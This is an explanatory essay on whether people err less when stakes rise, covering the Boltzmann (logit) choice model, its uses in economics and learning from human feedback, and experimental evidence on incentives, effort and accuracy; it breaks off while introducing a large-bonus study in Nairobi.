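# Do people make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher?

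## What the Boltzmann model says about stakes and mistakes

The Boltzmann model is a formula for how often a person will pick each of several options, given what each option is worth to them. People in the model pick better options more often, but they sometimes choose badly because every option has some chance of being picked. A mistake becomes exponentially rarer as the loss from making it grows. Economists, who call the formula logit choice, have used it since the 1970s to predict things like how commuters travel to work, and computer scientists use it to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Only observation can show whether real people also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

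Anyone who infers what people want from what they choose has to assume something about whether people make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher. Suppose a woman turns down a job at twice her salary. An observer who thinks people seldom err over large sums will conclude that she has strong reasons to dislike the job, while one who thinks people err about as often over large sums as over small ones will give more weight to the possibility that she misjudged. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the first observer's reasoning to robots. If a person rushes to switch a robot off, the robot should infer that what it was about to do was very bad. That inference is only as reliable as the assumption that people rarely hit the switch by mistake when a lot depends on it.

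### The formula and its origins

Write $v(c)$ for the value of option $c$. The chance of choosing $c$ is

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta v(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta v(c')}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. The number β, the rationality parameter, sets how strongly choices follow value. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best option. Economists often write λ for the same number. With two options, only the gap between their values matters. If the gap is Δ, the chance of picking the worse option is

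$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta\Delta}}$$

When β = 1, a gap of 1 gives an error rate of about 27%, a gap of 2 about 12%, a gap of 5 about 0.7%, and a gap of 10 about 0.005%, or one mistake in roughly 22,000 choices. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of choosing correctly by about 2.7.

The average loss per decision is the gap times the error rate. At β = 1, this loss peaks at about 0.28 when the gap is about 1.3, then falls to 0.03 at a gap of 5 and 0.0005 at a gap of 10. So if the model is right and β is the same for all decisions, nearly all the harm people do themselves comes from close calls. This conflicts with the belief that people often lose large sums through bad mortgages or pension choices.

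The formula has several inventors. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the idea to experiments in which people compared the strength of two lights or two sounds, and answered with some randomness when the difference was small. The psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled such judgements in 1927. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo wrote down the version for pairs a year later to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found it again in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry version, player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$, where π is a player's strength. Replacing π with $e^{\beta v}$ gives the two-option formula above. The psychologist Duncan Luce covered larger sets in 1959, starting from the axiom that the relative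 odds of choosing two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. The name Boltzmann comes from physics, where β is an inverse temperature. *Evolution of value-based decision-making preferences in the population* (2017) explains that models of decision-making took this term from thermodynamics. People with a low β choose more randomly, just as hotter systems behave more randomly.

These origins leave the role of stakes unclear. A large difference between two lights is easy to see, even when nobody loses anything by getting it wrong. In a decision about money, a larger gap between the options may make the better one easier to spot, and it also makes a mistake more expensive. The formula does not distinguish these two effects. An experimenter can separate them by raising the prize while keeping the problem equally hard.

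The economist Daniel McFadden gave the formula a basis in economic theory, in work that includes *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). In his random-utility model, people always choose the option they value most, but the researcher can't observe part of that value and treats it as a random disturbance. If the disturbances are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, the logit formula follows exactly. According to the official Nobel Prize (2018) account of his work, β is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the disturbances, so β is higher when the unobserved part of value varies less.

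On this reading, the variation in people's choices need not come from mistakes. McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) pointed out that one person whose values fluctuate is formally equivalent to a crowd of people with fixed but different values. If the choices come from such a crowd, nobody is making a mistake, and a commuter who takes the slow bus does so because they like the bus. A researcher therefore needs a standard from outside the formula to call a choice a mistake.

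The error rate also depends on the number of options. At β = 1, it is 12% when a good option has one alternative worth 2 less, and 55% when it has nine such alternatives. That increase may be reasonable if the nine are really different, but it makes no sense if they differ only in colour. McFadden gave the example of a choice between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a second bicycle that differs only in colour and trim should leave the pony's share about the same, but under Luce's axiom it falls from a half to a third. Error rates from experiments with different numbers of options are therefore hard to compare, whatever the payments.

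### Five meanings of "stakes"

The Boltzmann model predicts that people make fewer errors when the gap between the payoffs is wider. If one savings account pays £20 a year and another pays £10, multiplying both payoffs by ten widens the gap from £10 to £100, so the model predicts fewer errors. In the model, the payoff scale affects errors only by changing this gap.

A decision can also involve large sums because the general level of payoffs is high. If £1,000 is added to both accounts, so that they pay £1,020 and £1,010, the model predicts no change in behaviour, because the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator of the formula and cancels. *Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets* (2018) compares a pair of routes with travel times of 1 and 6 to a pair with times of 100 and 105. The difference is 5 in each case, so logit gives both pairs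 the same choice probabilities, though few people would expect travellers to behave that way. Similarly, buying a house is a high-stakes decision in the everyday sense, but a buyer who is torn between two similar houses may face only a small gap in value, and the model then predicts frequent mistakes.

The formula has no term for irreversibility. An analyst can include it through the values, because a bad choice that nobody can undo does more harm in the long run than one that lasts a week, which widens the gap in value between the options. But the model gives two decisions with the same gap the same error rate, even if only one is permanent. It doesn't account for any extra care people take because they can't undo a decision.

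The model also leaves out felt pressure, meaning the racing heart and the thought of the consequences of failure. If β is fixed and above zero, errors always fall as the gap widens. For people to do worse when the payoffs rise tenfold, β would have to drop to less than a tenth of its former value. A lower β can be fitted to the data afterward, but the formula doesn't predict the drop.

### Kinds of mistake

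Researchers also use "error" to mean different things, most simply a wrong answer to a question that has a right one. Suppose a multiple-choice question offers four answers and pays £10 for the correct one. If the value of an answer is what it pays, each wrong answer is worth £10 less than the right one, and at β = 1 per pound the model predicts almost no mistakes, however hard the question, which cannot be right. A defender of the model can fairly reply that values should reflect what the chooser expects, so that someone with no idea of the answer sees four equal gambles. But then someone who thinks a wrong answer is the most likely to be correct will pick it more reliably as the prize goes up. In the model, higher stakes make people follow their beliefs more closely, which improves their answers only if the beliefs are good.

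An option is dominated if another one is better whatever happens and whatever the chooser likes, as £10 in cash is better than £9 in cash. The Boltzmann model makes no exception for dominated options, and the chance of picking one still depends only on the gap in value. At β = 1 per pound, the model predicts that 27% of people would take the £9. Presumably hardly anyone would, because the comparison is so easy.

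There is evidence that ease of comparison matters apart from the gap in value between two options. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) measures difficulty by the ratio of that gap to how dissimilar the options are overall. In one of its experiments, the researchers set the value of every option, so they could control for the gap exactly. The ratio predicted difficulty just as well with that control. This counts against any model in which the gap alone determines the error rate, although it does not show what larger payments would do.

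For choices between lotteries, the same work counts a choice as an error when it goes against the risk preferences that the researchers estimated. This standard is weaker than comparing choices with a right answer, because someone with unusual tastes can fail it without making a mistake. Measuring inconsistency avoids this problem. If someone chooses differently when given the same problem again, at least one of the two choices goes against any fixed preference, unless the options were equally good. In choices between earlier and later payments, *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* found inconsistency in around 5% of the problems with the highest ratio and about four times that in the problems with the lowest. But this measure misses mistakes that people make every time.

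Finally, people sometimes make a good choice but fail to carry it out, as when a footballer aims for the corner and hits the post. The Boltzmann model describes which option a person selects, so it is little help in explaining these failures. A study of penalty kicks therefore tests something different from a study of pension choices.

### Constant error rates and scale invariance

The simplest alternative to the Boltzmann model is a constant error rate, where people choose at random with some fixed probability, however much is at stake. Economists call such a lapse a tremble. If people choose at random 10% of the time and correctly otherwise, they choose the worse of two options 5% of the time.

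People may instead respond to payoffs in relative terms. A choice rule is scale invariant if multiplying all payoffs by the same factor leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The constant error rate has this property, and so does the simplest Luce rule, in which the chance of choosing an option is its payoff divided by the sum of all the payoffs. Under this ratio rule, a wider gap between payoffs still reduces errors, provided the payoffs do not all increase. Goeree and colleagues note that the rule works only for positive payoffs and that adding a constant to every payoff changes the choice probabilities.

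| Payoffs of the two options | Boltzmann model (β = 1) | Ratio rule | Constant error rate (10% of choices at random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 27% | 33% | 5% |
| 6 and 1 (wider gap) | 0.7% | 14% | 5% |
| 20 and 10 (everything times ten) | 0.005% | 33% | 5% |
| 12 and 11 (ten added to both) | 27% | 48% | 5% |

*Chance of choosing the worse option under three rules.*

Raising the payoffs from 2 and 1 to 20 and 10 nearly eliminates mistakes in the Boltzmann model but doesn't change how often they happen under the other two rules. The choice of rule also affects how confidently an observer can infer preferences from choices. Suppose an observer knows that one of two options is worth 10 more to somebody, does not know which, and sees the person pick the first. The odds that the person really prefers the first are about 22,000 to 1 under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and 19 to 1 under the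 constant error rate in the table.

Researchers can combine the Boltzmann model with a constant error rate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the human follows the Boltzmann model 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. With two options, the random choices are wrong half the time, so the overall error rate can't fall below 5%. It is close to the plain Boltzmann model's when the stakes are low, and levels off near 5% as they rise.

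The Boltzmann formula can also be scale invariant. If the value of a sum of money is its logarithm, so that each doubling adds the same amount of value, then $e^{\beta \ln m}$ is just $m^{\beta}$. The formula becomes a ratio rule with each payoff raised to the power β, a version that Goeree and colleagues also give. Multiplying every payoff by ten then leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels. So the formula predicts that larger payments reduce errors only if value rises more or less in proportion to money.

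### Why choices alone do not reveal β

In the formula, β and value appear only multiplied together. A person who picks the better of two options 73% of the time may have β = 1 and face a value gap of 1, or have β = 0.1 and face a gap of 10. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that scaling up every value by some factor has exactly the same effect on choices as scaling up β by that factor. A researcher who sees a shopper choose more reliably between cars than between chocolate bars therefore cannot tell whether the shopper chose more carefully between the cars or the difference between them mattered more to the shopper.

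A researcher can set the units by convention, for instance by giving the worst outcome a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. This makes β well defined, but it can hide the stakes. If the researcher rescales a £1 decision and a £100 decision separately so that each runs from 0 to 1, a person with the same β per pound in both will seem to have a β a hundred times higher in the £100 decision. Kaufmann and colleagues report that estimating β requires a calibration reward, a case in which the researcher already knows the values. Methods that learn from human feedback usually treat β as fixed. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes letting it vary with the reliability of each judgement.

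Theory gives no strong reason to expect a fixed β. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by imagining a person who is satisfied if their average result is within some amount, the slack, of the best possible result. The Boltzmann model is then the maximum-entropy choice rule, the one that adds the fewest assumptions about the person. But this makes β depend on the slack and the size of the gap. A slack of 0.27 gives an error rate of 27% at a gap of 1, which corresponds to a β of 1. The same slack gives 2.7% at a gap of 10, which corresponds to a β of about 0.36 and is far above the 0.005% predicted if β stays at 1. If the slack grows in proportion to the payoffs, the error rate does not fall at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions another justification, in which people must spend energy to find out which option is best. β would stay constant if the energy needed for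 a given amount of thinking stayed the same, though no amount of thinking helps someone who lacks the knowledge to answer.

Suppose people choose correctly 73% of the time when the gap is £1, and an experimenter then multiplies the payments by ten. If β per pound stays constant, the model predicts one error in 22,000 choices. If people instead choose correctly 90% of the time, errors have fallen from 27% to 10%, but β has also fallen, from 1 to about 0.22 per pound. For β to rise, people would have to make fewer than one error in 22,000 choices. The claim that errors fall when stakes rise is therefore much weaker than the claim that β rises. Experimenters can establish the weaker claim using a test with right answers, without measuring anyone's values, as long as people prefer more money to less. To establish the stronger claim, they need to know the payoffs and make an assumption about how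 much the money is worth to people.

Researchers hold three main views on how stakes affect mistakes. Some think people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, broadly as the Boltzmann model predicts. Others think higher stakes make people try harder but seldom make them more accurate. Still others think very high stakes make people perform worse than they would when the stakes are lower.

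## The view that higher stakes make people err less

In 1986 the economist Richard Thaler described how his colleagues dismissed experiments that showed people reasoning badly. One common reply was "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right." Thaler answered that only evidence could settle whether this was true. *Cognitive Biases*, by Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, quotes this exchange at the start and reports a test that offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income.

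The view that higher stakes reduce mistakes was a reasonable reply to psychologists at the time, because they often asked hypothetical questions and people lost nothing by answering carelessly. Thaler (2016), in *Behavioral Economics*, recalls that critics also expected people to make fewer mistakes with practice, and often made both points together. He accepts that people pay more attention when buying a car than when ordering lunch, but objects that high stakes and practice seldom go together. A household buys milk twice a week and soon learns how much it needs, whereas few people choose a career or a spouse often enough to get good at it. If he is right, any reduction in mistakes when stakes are high has to come mostly from the stakes themselves, with little help from practice.

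### Accuracy as something people pay for

*Monetary Rewards and Decision Cost in Experimental Economics* (Smith and Walker, 1993) presents a model in which people decide more accurately when they put in more effort, which is one reason money might reduce mistakes. Smith (2000), in a book chapter of the same title, defines error as the difference between a person's actual decision and the one that would be best if deciding took no effort.

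Suppose someone has to choose a number, such as a bid in an auction. Close to the best number a small error costs very little, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. Let σ² be the average squared error, $k$ a number that sets how fast the loss grows, and $s$ the payoff scale. The person then expects to lose $sk\sigma^2$ by deciding imperfectly. Effort $z$ reduces σ² but costs $c$ per unit, so the person chooses the effort that minimises

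$$s\,k\,\sigma^2(z) + c\,z$$

Higher payoffs increase the first term but not the second. An hour of thought may be worth the trouble for £100 but not for £1, so the person works harder and σ² falls.

Suppose that doubling the effort halves the average squared error, σ², as happens when someone averages twice as many independent guesses. The best level of effort then rises with the square root of the payoff scale. If payoffs are multiplied by 100, the person works ten times as hard and σ² falls to a tenth. But the money lost through errors rises tenfold, because an error of a given size now costs 100 times as much. In the Boltzmann model with a fixed β, by contrast, the average loss shrinks towards zero once the payoff gap between the options is large. Smith and Walker's account can therefore be right even if people lose a lot of money in big decisions.

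Smith also uses the model to explain why people in experiments often miss the best choice by a little. In one example, four bidders compete in a sealed-bid auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. The item is worth between $0 and $10 to each bidder, with every amount equally likely. If nobody minds risk, then according to standard theory, each should offer three-quarters of what the item is worth to them. A bidder who values it at $8 should offer $6, which earns $1.02 on average. Offering $6.50 earns 98 cents on average, so a 50-cent mistake costs about 5 cents. Few people would think hard to save that. If every payoff were twenty times larger, the same mistake would cost nearly a dollar.

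Smith and Walker (1993), in *Rewards, Experience and Decision Costs in First Price Auctions*, ran first-price auctions with up to twenty times the normal payoffs, so that a bidder could earn as much as $250. Bidders in such experiments consistently offer more than theory predicts for people who don't mind risk, and critics had attributed this to how little money a bidder loses by bidding wrongly. Higher payoffs made the bids significantly less scattered, but the slope relating people's bids to their values hardly changed. Smith and Walker think risk aversion can explain the high bids. If so, bidding high was not a mistake that higher payoffs should have removed.

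Their survey of 31 experimental studies found much the same. In virtually all of them, larger rewards reduced the variance of people's decisions around the predicted outcome, but the typical decision moved towards the prediction in only some. Reducing scatter helps people whose errors go in both directions but does little for someone who consistently makes the same error.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this view. In *Bidding Behavior and Decision Costs in Field Experiments*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2000) sold nearly $10,000 worth of sports cards in sealed-bid auctions. Bidders showed more of the strategic behavior that theory predicts when cards were worth $70 than when they were worth $3. Bidders with more experience of card auctions also bid more strategically.

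Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, call Smith and Walker's account a labour theory and point out two assumptions behind it. One is that people dislike mental effort as they dislike physical effort, and will do more of it for more money. The other is that they already have the mental skills they need, so that effort improves the result. The theory does not account for people who enjoy thinking, who are especially likely to volunteer for experiments, or for people whose skills do not fit the task.

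In one experiment in Camerer and Hogarth's review, how much incentives helped depended on the task. Libby and Lipe (1992) showed people 28 controls that an accountant might look for when auditing a firm. They paid some participants a flat fee and others 10 cents for each item they remembered, with a bonus for the best performers. Those paid per item worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 items, compared with 9.8 for those paid a flat fee. When participants only had to recognise the items in a new list, the incentives made almost no difference, with scores of 16.3 and 15.8.

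Thaler's favourite counterexample concerns two bets. One gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $10, and the other an 11 in 36 chance of winning $30. Many people would rather have the first bet but ask a higher price to sell the second, which is inconsistent. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that this happened because nobody had played for real money, and tested the idea in 1979. With real money at stake, people paid more attention and their answers became less noisy, but the inconsistency became more common. Thaler says he knows of no cognitive error that has been replicated with hypothetical questions but disappears when the stakes are significant.

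Cox and Sadiraj (2018), in *Incentives*, agree that payment alone does not remove this inconsistency, but add that it disappears when people make the decision repeatedly in a market with large payoffs, as Cox and Grether found in 1996. That result supports the economists only if people can get practice at high-stakes decisions, which Thaler disputes. Cox and Sadiraj also suggest that higher pay may by itself lead a lazy or distracted person to make the effort to understand a task, but that someone who wrongly believes they already understand it has no reason to think again.

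### Attention as a cost

The theory of rational inattention makes a similar argument about information. Matějka and McKay (2011) give the example of an employer who can interview candidates before hiring one. Interviews would reveal who is best, but they take time, so the employer has to decide how much to find out and about whom. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), they prove that the best strategy for someone in this position leads to choices that follow a generalised version of the Boltzmann formula.

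They measure information by how much it reduces uncertainty, and assume that each unit has the same cost, written here as κ. The person maximises the average value of what they choose, minus κ times the information they gather. The chance of choosing option $c$ is then

$$P(c) = \frac{P_0(c)\,e^{v(c)/\kappa}}{\sum_{c'} P_0(c')\,e^{v(c')/\kappa}}$$

where $P_0(c)$ is how often the person picks $c$ on average across all the situations they might face. It depends on what they believed beforehand. If all the options look alike before any investigation, the $P_0$ terms are equal and cancel, which leaves the Boltzmann model with β = 1/κ.

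It follows that multiplying payoffs has the same effect as making attention cheaper. If $V$ is the average value of the choices and $I$ is the information gathered, a person whose payoffs rise by a factor $s$ maximises

$$sV - \kappa I = s\left(V - \frac{\kappa}{s}I\right)$$

The factor outside the brackets doesn't affect which strategy is best, so a person with ten times the payoffs behaves exactly like someone whose attention costs a tenth as much. Suppose κ is £1 and two options look equally good beforehand. If one is worth £1 more than the other, the best strategy is to gather only 16% of the information needed to be certain which is better, and the person errs 27% of the time. If it is worth £10 more, the best strategy is to gather over 99.9% of that information.

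Prior beliefs can change this picture. Suppose a shopper knows from experience that brand A is the better buy nine times out of ten, and κ is again £1. For any gap below about £2.20, the best policy is to buy A without looking, so the shopper errs 10% of the time whether the gap is 20p or £2. Above that, checking is worthwhile, and at a gap of £5 the error rate is down to 0.7%. Under the theory, then, a habit can survive a modest increase in stakes but disappear when the stakes rise further.

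Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh tested the theory in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2023). They showed people screens of red and blue dots, paid them for judging the mix correctly, and found that people were more attentive when a correct answer earned more. More flexible versions of the information cost fit the results better than the specific one Matějka and McKay assume. In an older experiment by Kahneman and Peavler (1969), described by Camerer and Hogarth, people learned pairs of digits and nouns, and later recalled 55% of the nouns that earned them 5 cents but 18% of those that earned 1 cent. Their pupils also widened slightly more for the better-paid pairs, a physical sign of effort. But the same people learned both kinds of pair, so they may have improved on the valuable ones partly by neglecting the others.

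Shoppers also seem to notice larger taxes more. In most of the United States, shops leave sales tax off the shelf price and add it at the till. Dmitry Taubinsky and Alex Rees-Jones, in *Attention Variation and Welfare* (2018), ran an online shopping experiment with 2,998 consumers. On average, people reacted to the ordinary tax as if it were only 25% of its true size. When the researchers tripled the tax, attention to it nearly doubled. This supports the idea that people correct costlier mistakes, but the correction was far from complete. People still overlooked about twice as much money under the tripled tax, since ignoring three-quarters of an 8% tax means overlooking 6% of the price, while ignoring about half of a 24% tax means overlooking about 12%.

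### Errors in games

In a game, how much a player loses by making a mistake depends on what the other players do. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey accounted for this in 1995 with quantal response equilibrium, in which every player makes Boltzmann-like errors and correctly anticipates how often the others will err. Goeree and colleagues explain that as the noise shrinks, the players approach Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses the best reply to the others' choices.

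In a game, multiplying one player's payoffs reduces that player's errors if the other players' behaviour stays fixed, as in an individual decision. But if the other players' payoffs rise too, their behaviour changes, which can narrow the payoff gap between the first player's good and bad actions.

Raising the stakes can reduce mistakes less when people respond to each other than when one person responds alone, as a congestion game used by Goeree and colleagues illustrates. Two people each choose between two places. The first is worth £1.25 minus a crowding penalty, in pounds, equal to the chance that the other person goes there too. The second is always worth 50p. If β, the players' sensitivity to payoffs, is 1 per pound, each chooses the first place 55% of the time, and it is then worth 20p more than the second. If all the payoffs were multiplied by ten and only one player responded, that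 player would choose the first place 88% of the time. When both respond, the first place becomes more crowded and its advantage shrinks, so each chooses it only 68% of the time. Almost a third of choices are still for the worse place, though each loses less relative to the payoffs. When McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber later multiplied the payoffs in simple games, they found little support for the predicted changes.

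Very large payoffs did move people towards equilibrium in some experiments. In a centipede game, players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share of a pot, or to pass and let the pot grow. If everyone reasons backwards from the last turn, the first player should stop at once, but very few people do. Cox and Sadiraj describe a three-player version that Rapoport and colleagues ran in 2003. In the last 15 of 60 rounds, 2.6% of games ended at the first turn when the largest possible prize was $25.60, compared with 72% when it was $2,560.

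These figures support the economists' view less than they appear to. Participants had dozens of rounds to learn, so practice contributed along with the stakes. When Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) used payoffs ten times larger than those in the first centipede experiment, students played much as the earlier students had. Chess masters playing each other stopped at the first turn in more than 73% of games, even when they played only once. Passing also isn't necessarily a mistake, because a player who expects the next player to pass can earn more by passing. The rate of early stopping shows how close people come to equilibrium, not how often they choose badly given what others do.

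### An experiment that raised one player's prize at a time

In *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour*, Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves (2020) designed an experiment to separate these effects. They recruited 834 people online in January 2020 and another 880 in January 2026, and each made one choice that could earn them a bonus. Participants learned the size of their own and their opponent's prize only after practising on two other games without payment or feedback.

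Each person played one of two games with four options. Payoffs were in points, and each point gave a 1% chance of winning a prize instead of $2.00. The prize was either $22.00 or $2.50. Choosing an option worth ten points less therefore cost $2.00 on average with the large prize, forty times as much as the 5 cents it cost with the small one. The researchers also matched participants so that nobody's choice affected the person whose choice affected them. They could therefore change a player's own prize while keeping the opponents' behaviour the same.

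In the easier game, two of the four options are dominated. If a player assumes that the opponent will also avoid them, one of the two remaining options is better whatever else the opponent does. This option is the dominance solution, and reaching it takes two steps of reasoning. In the harder game, only one option is dominated, and reaching the dominance solution takes three steps.

| Game | Own prize | Opponent's prize | Chose a dominated option | Chose the dominance solution | Chose the best reply to actual opponents | Average time (seconds) |
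|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | $2.50 | $2.50 | 28% | 32% | 32% | 66 |
| Easier | $2.50 | $22.00 | 26% | 37% | 37% | 62 |
| Easier | $22.00 | $2.50 | 15% | 50% | 50% | 82 |
| Easier | $22.00 | $22.00 | 15% | 57% | 57% | 97 |
| Harder | $2.50 | $2.50 | 11% | 14% | 32% | 55 |
| Harder | $2.50 | $22.00 | 12% | 16% | 34% | 70 |
| Harder | $22.00 | $2.50 | 6% | 14% | 43% | 94 |
| Harder | $22.00 | $22.00 | 6% | 15% | 48% | 114 |

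*Choices and response times in the experiment by Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves.*

Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves found that people made fewer mistakes for the larger prize by every measure that did not require them to expect perfect reasoning from their opponents. After adjustment for differences between participants, the larger prize reduced dominated choices by 13 percentage points in the easier game and 5 in the harder one. It raised the rate of best replies to opponents' actual behaviour by 20 and 13 points. Participants also stated what they expected their opponents to do. The share who chose the best option given those expectations was 40–50% with the small prize and 60–70% with the large one. The opponent's prize had little effect on people's choices.

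In the harder game, the larger prize did not make the dominance solution more common. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves conclude that moderate incentives may not be enough to get people to reason that far. But the dominance solution was not the most profitable choice in that game, because too few opponents reasoned the same way. Against opponents playing for the small prize, it earned about 34 points on average, while the option one step less sophisticated earned 48. The larger prize made this more profitable option much more common.

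The larger prize also made people take over 40% longer to respond. Among participants with the same prize, those who took longer chose better replies. When the researchers held response time constant, the effect of the prize on best replies shrank from 20 points to 14 in the easier game, and from 13 to 9 in the harder one. This suggests that extra thinking accounts for part of the improvement, though people who understood the game better may also have chosen to spend longer on it. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves note that Andrew Caplin and co-authors (2020) found a similar effect outside games: higher rewards made people spend longer on a task, and how much their performance improved depended on the task's complexity.

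The larger prize made people act more consistently on what they believed, but improved their predictions of their opponents only a little. Their choices followed their own expectations much more closely than their opponents' actual behaviour. A Boltzmann model of those choices had a mean squared error more than 40% lower when it was based on people's stated expectations than when it was based on what their opponents really did.

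The Boltzmann model with a fixed β predicts a much larger improvement than occurred. In the easier game, the third option is dominated by the second. When both players had the small prize, people picked the second option 2.3 times as often as the third. For people with the large prize whose opponents had the small one, the payoff gap between these options was forty times wider. If β per dollar had stayed the same, this would have raised the ratio to hundreds of trillions. It rose to 3.7, so β per dollar was roughly a twenty-fifth of its value with the small prize. One possible reason is that some participants click without thinking whatever the prize, as in a model with a constant error rate.

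### How far the results extend

The results suggest that people with the small prize did not give up out of disappointment. They did no worse when their opponent could win $22 than when both could win only $2.50, and their choices matched their own expectations far more often than the 25% that random choice would produce. The second round of the experiment, in 2026, drew less attention to the size of the prizes and produced broadly the same effects.

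Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves are cautious about generalising their results. They studied single decisions, without feedback, in two artificial games. They regard response time as an imperfect measure of effort, and their evidence that longer thinking improves choices is only correlational. Even their large prize was modest compared with what is at stake in a mortgage or a career. King's College London's summary of the research, *Do higher stakes make for better decisions?* (2026), adds that experiments with small payments may make people look less strategic than they can be, and that predictions of very sophisticated behaviour may fail when a task is complex and the rewards are small.

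They suggest that when stakes are very low, even a large proportional increase may change nothing, as with the shopper who buys brand A without looking. When stakes are already very high, raising them further may have little effect, or may cause enough stress to make people reason worse. They expect the same pattern to hold for prizes somewhat larger or smaller than those they used, and make no claim about payments worth a month's salary or more.

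## The view that stakes raise effort but seldom accuracy

Extra effort prevents mistakes only if people know how to use it. Someone who can't read Greek won't translate a page of it correctly for £1 or £1,000, however long they spend on it. Researchers who take this view accept that higher stakes make people try harder, but they think many mistakes happen because people lack know-how that they can't learn in the time available, even with more effort.

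### Effort, skill and the task

Camerer and Hogarth added skill to Smith and Walker's account of effort. They compared making a decision to factory production, where output depends on labour, capital and the production process. In a decision, labour is mental effort. Capital is what a person already knows how to do, such as applying a formula or a trick learned from similar problems. The production process is what the task demands. Useful skills take days or years to build, so a bigger bonus can increase people's effort during a one-hour experiment but can hardly improve their skills.

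Effort can sometimes make up for missing skill. Suppose a traveller wants the cheapest route across a country and must pass through one of three towns at each of four stages. A patient person could price all 81 routes. Someone who knows to work backwards from the destination, keeping only the cheapest way onward from each town, needs about 30 sums. With ten stages there are 59,049 routes, but working backwards takes only 84 sums. A determined person might solve the four-stage problem without this method if the prize were large, but not the ten-stage one.

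Effort also adds little when a task is very easy. In a 1968 experiment by Kahneman, Peavler and Onuska, people heard four digits and repeated them after adding 0 or 1 to each. Judging by their pupils, they tried harder when the payment was larger, but they already got 88% right for the smaller payment and did no better for the larger one.

Other problems are too hard for effort to help. In one, a buyer bids for a company whose value only the owner knows. In the best-known version, the company is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to the owner, and is worth 50% more to the buyer. A bid of $60 loses money on average, though it looks sensible, because the owner accepts it only if the company is worth less than $60 to them. When the bid is accepted, the company is worth an average of $30 to the owner and $45 to the buyer, who therefore loses $15 on average. Every positive bid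 loses money on average for the same reason, so the best bid is zero. Samuelson and Bazerman found in 1985 that playing for real money did not change the typical bid.

Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that compared different levels of payment, and the most common result was no change in average performance. Payment helped most often in tasks where attention and persistence improve results, such as memorising and clerical work. In Libby and Lipe's accounting experiment, it helped people recall items but hardly helped them recognise items. Presumably people can recall more by searching their memory for longer, but extra effort does little to help them recognise an item.

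One of the clearest improvements from incentives came in a dull guessing game, in which people bet repeatedly on which of two lights would come on. One light came on more often, so the best strategy was to bet on it every time, but people tend to mix their bets. In an experiment by Siegel, Siegel and Andrews (1964), people bet on the more common light 70% of the time without payment and 93% of the time with the highest incentive. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people vary their bets to relieve boredom, and tolerate more boredom when they are paid to. If so, the players already knew the best strategy, and money made them more willing to follow it.

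In a few experiments, payment made people do worse. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave people the grades of 20 students and asked them to predict which students had won honours. Participants also got a simple formula that was right 70% of the time, and a warning that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants generally used the formula and got 66% right. Those paid 10 cents a prediction tended to abandon it for their own judgement, and got 63% right. A table in the review that reports these figures gives different ones, 70% for unpaid participants and 64% and 66% for two forms of payment, but payment lowered accuracy in both sets. The loss was small, and nobody measured effort directly, but people who want to do well might refuse to settle for a formula that is wrong 30% of the time.

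Sam Glucksberg's candle experiment (1962) shows more directly how the effect of payment depends on what people can already see. Participants had to fix a candle to a wall using a box of tacks, which they could do by emptying the box and using it as a shelf. Glucksberg offered some of them prizes for speed. With a visual clue to the solution, those offered prizes took 3.7 minutes on average, compared with 5.0 for the rest. Without the clue, those offered prizes took 11.1 minutes, compared with 7.4, and fewer of them solved it. Camerer and Hogarth think people who tried harder may have persisted with the obvious uses of the objects and so missed the surprising one.

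Camerer and Hogarth acknowledge weaknesses in their review. It covers every article that varied payments in four leading economics journals between 1990 and 1998, plus other experiments they happened to know about. They tell readers to treat the result as an informed essay or a set of conjectures. Many of the experiments were also small, so a real improvement could have gone unnoticed. Across the experiments, paying something instead of nothing often changed behaviour, but multiplying the payment by two, four or twenty seldom had much further effect. Camerer and Hogarth saw little reason to expect more from very large payments, though hardly anyone had tried them.

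### A month's income for a right answer

Enke and colleagues tested large bonuses in 2019 with 1,236 students, mostly from the University of Nairobi. They chose Kenya because they could afford such bonuses there. Every student first answered two questions for a flat fee, without knowing that a bonus would follow. The researchers then asked two questions of a different kind and offered either $1.30 or $130 if the student correctly answered one of them, picked at random. The larger bonus was 108% of the median student's monthly income. Adjusted for living costs, the two bonuses were worth about $23.50 and $2,350 in the United States.

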